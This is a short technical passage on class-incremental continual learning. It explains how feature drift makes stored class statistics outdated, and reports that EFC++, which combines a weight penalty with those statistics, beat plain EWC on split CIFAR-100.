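Stored averages and other feature statistics describe old images correctly only while the features stay the same. If the network keeps learning, images from old classes move in feature space and the stored statistics become outdated. Freezing the features avoids this but prevents later tasks from improving them. A weight penalty slows the drift, which keeps the statistics usable for longer, and the statistics allow the comparisons between old and new classes that the penalty lacks. EFC++ combines the two ideas and did far better than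 plain EWC on CIFAR-100 split into equal tasks.
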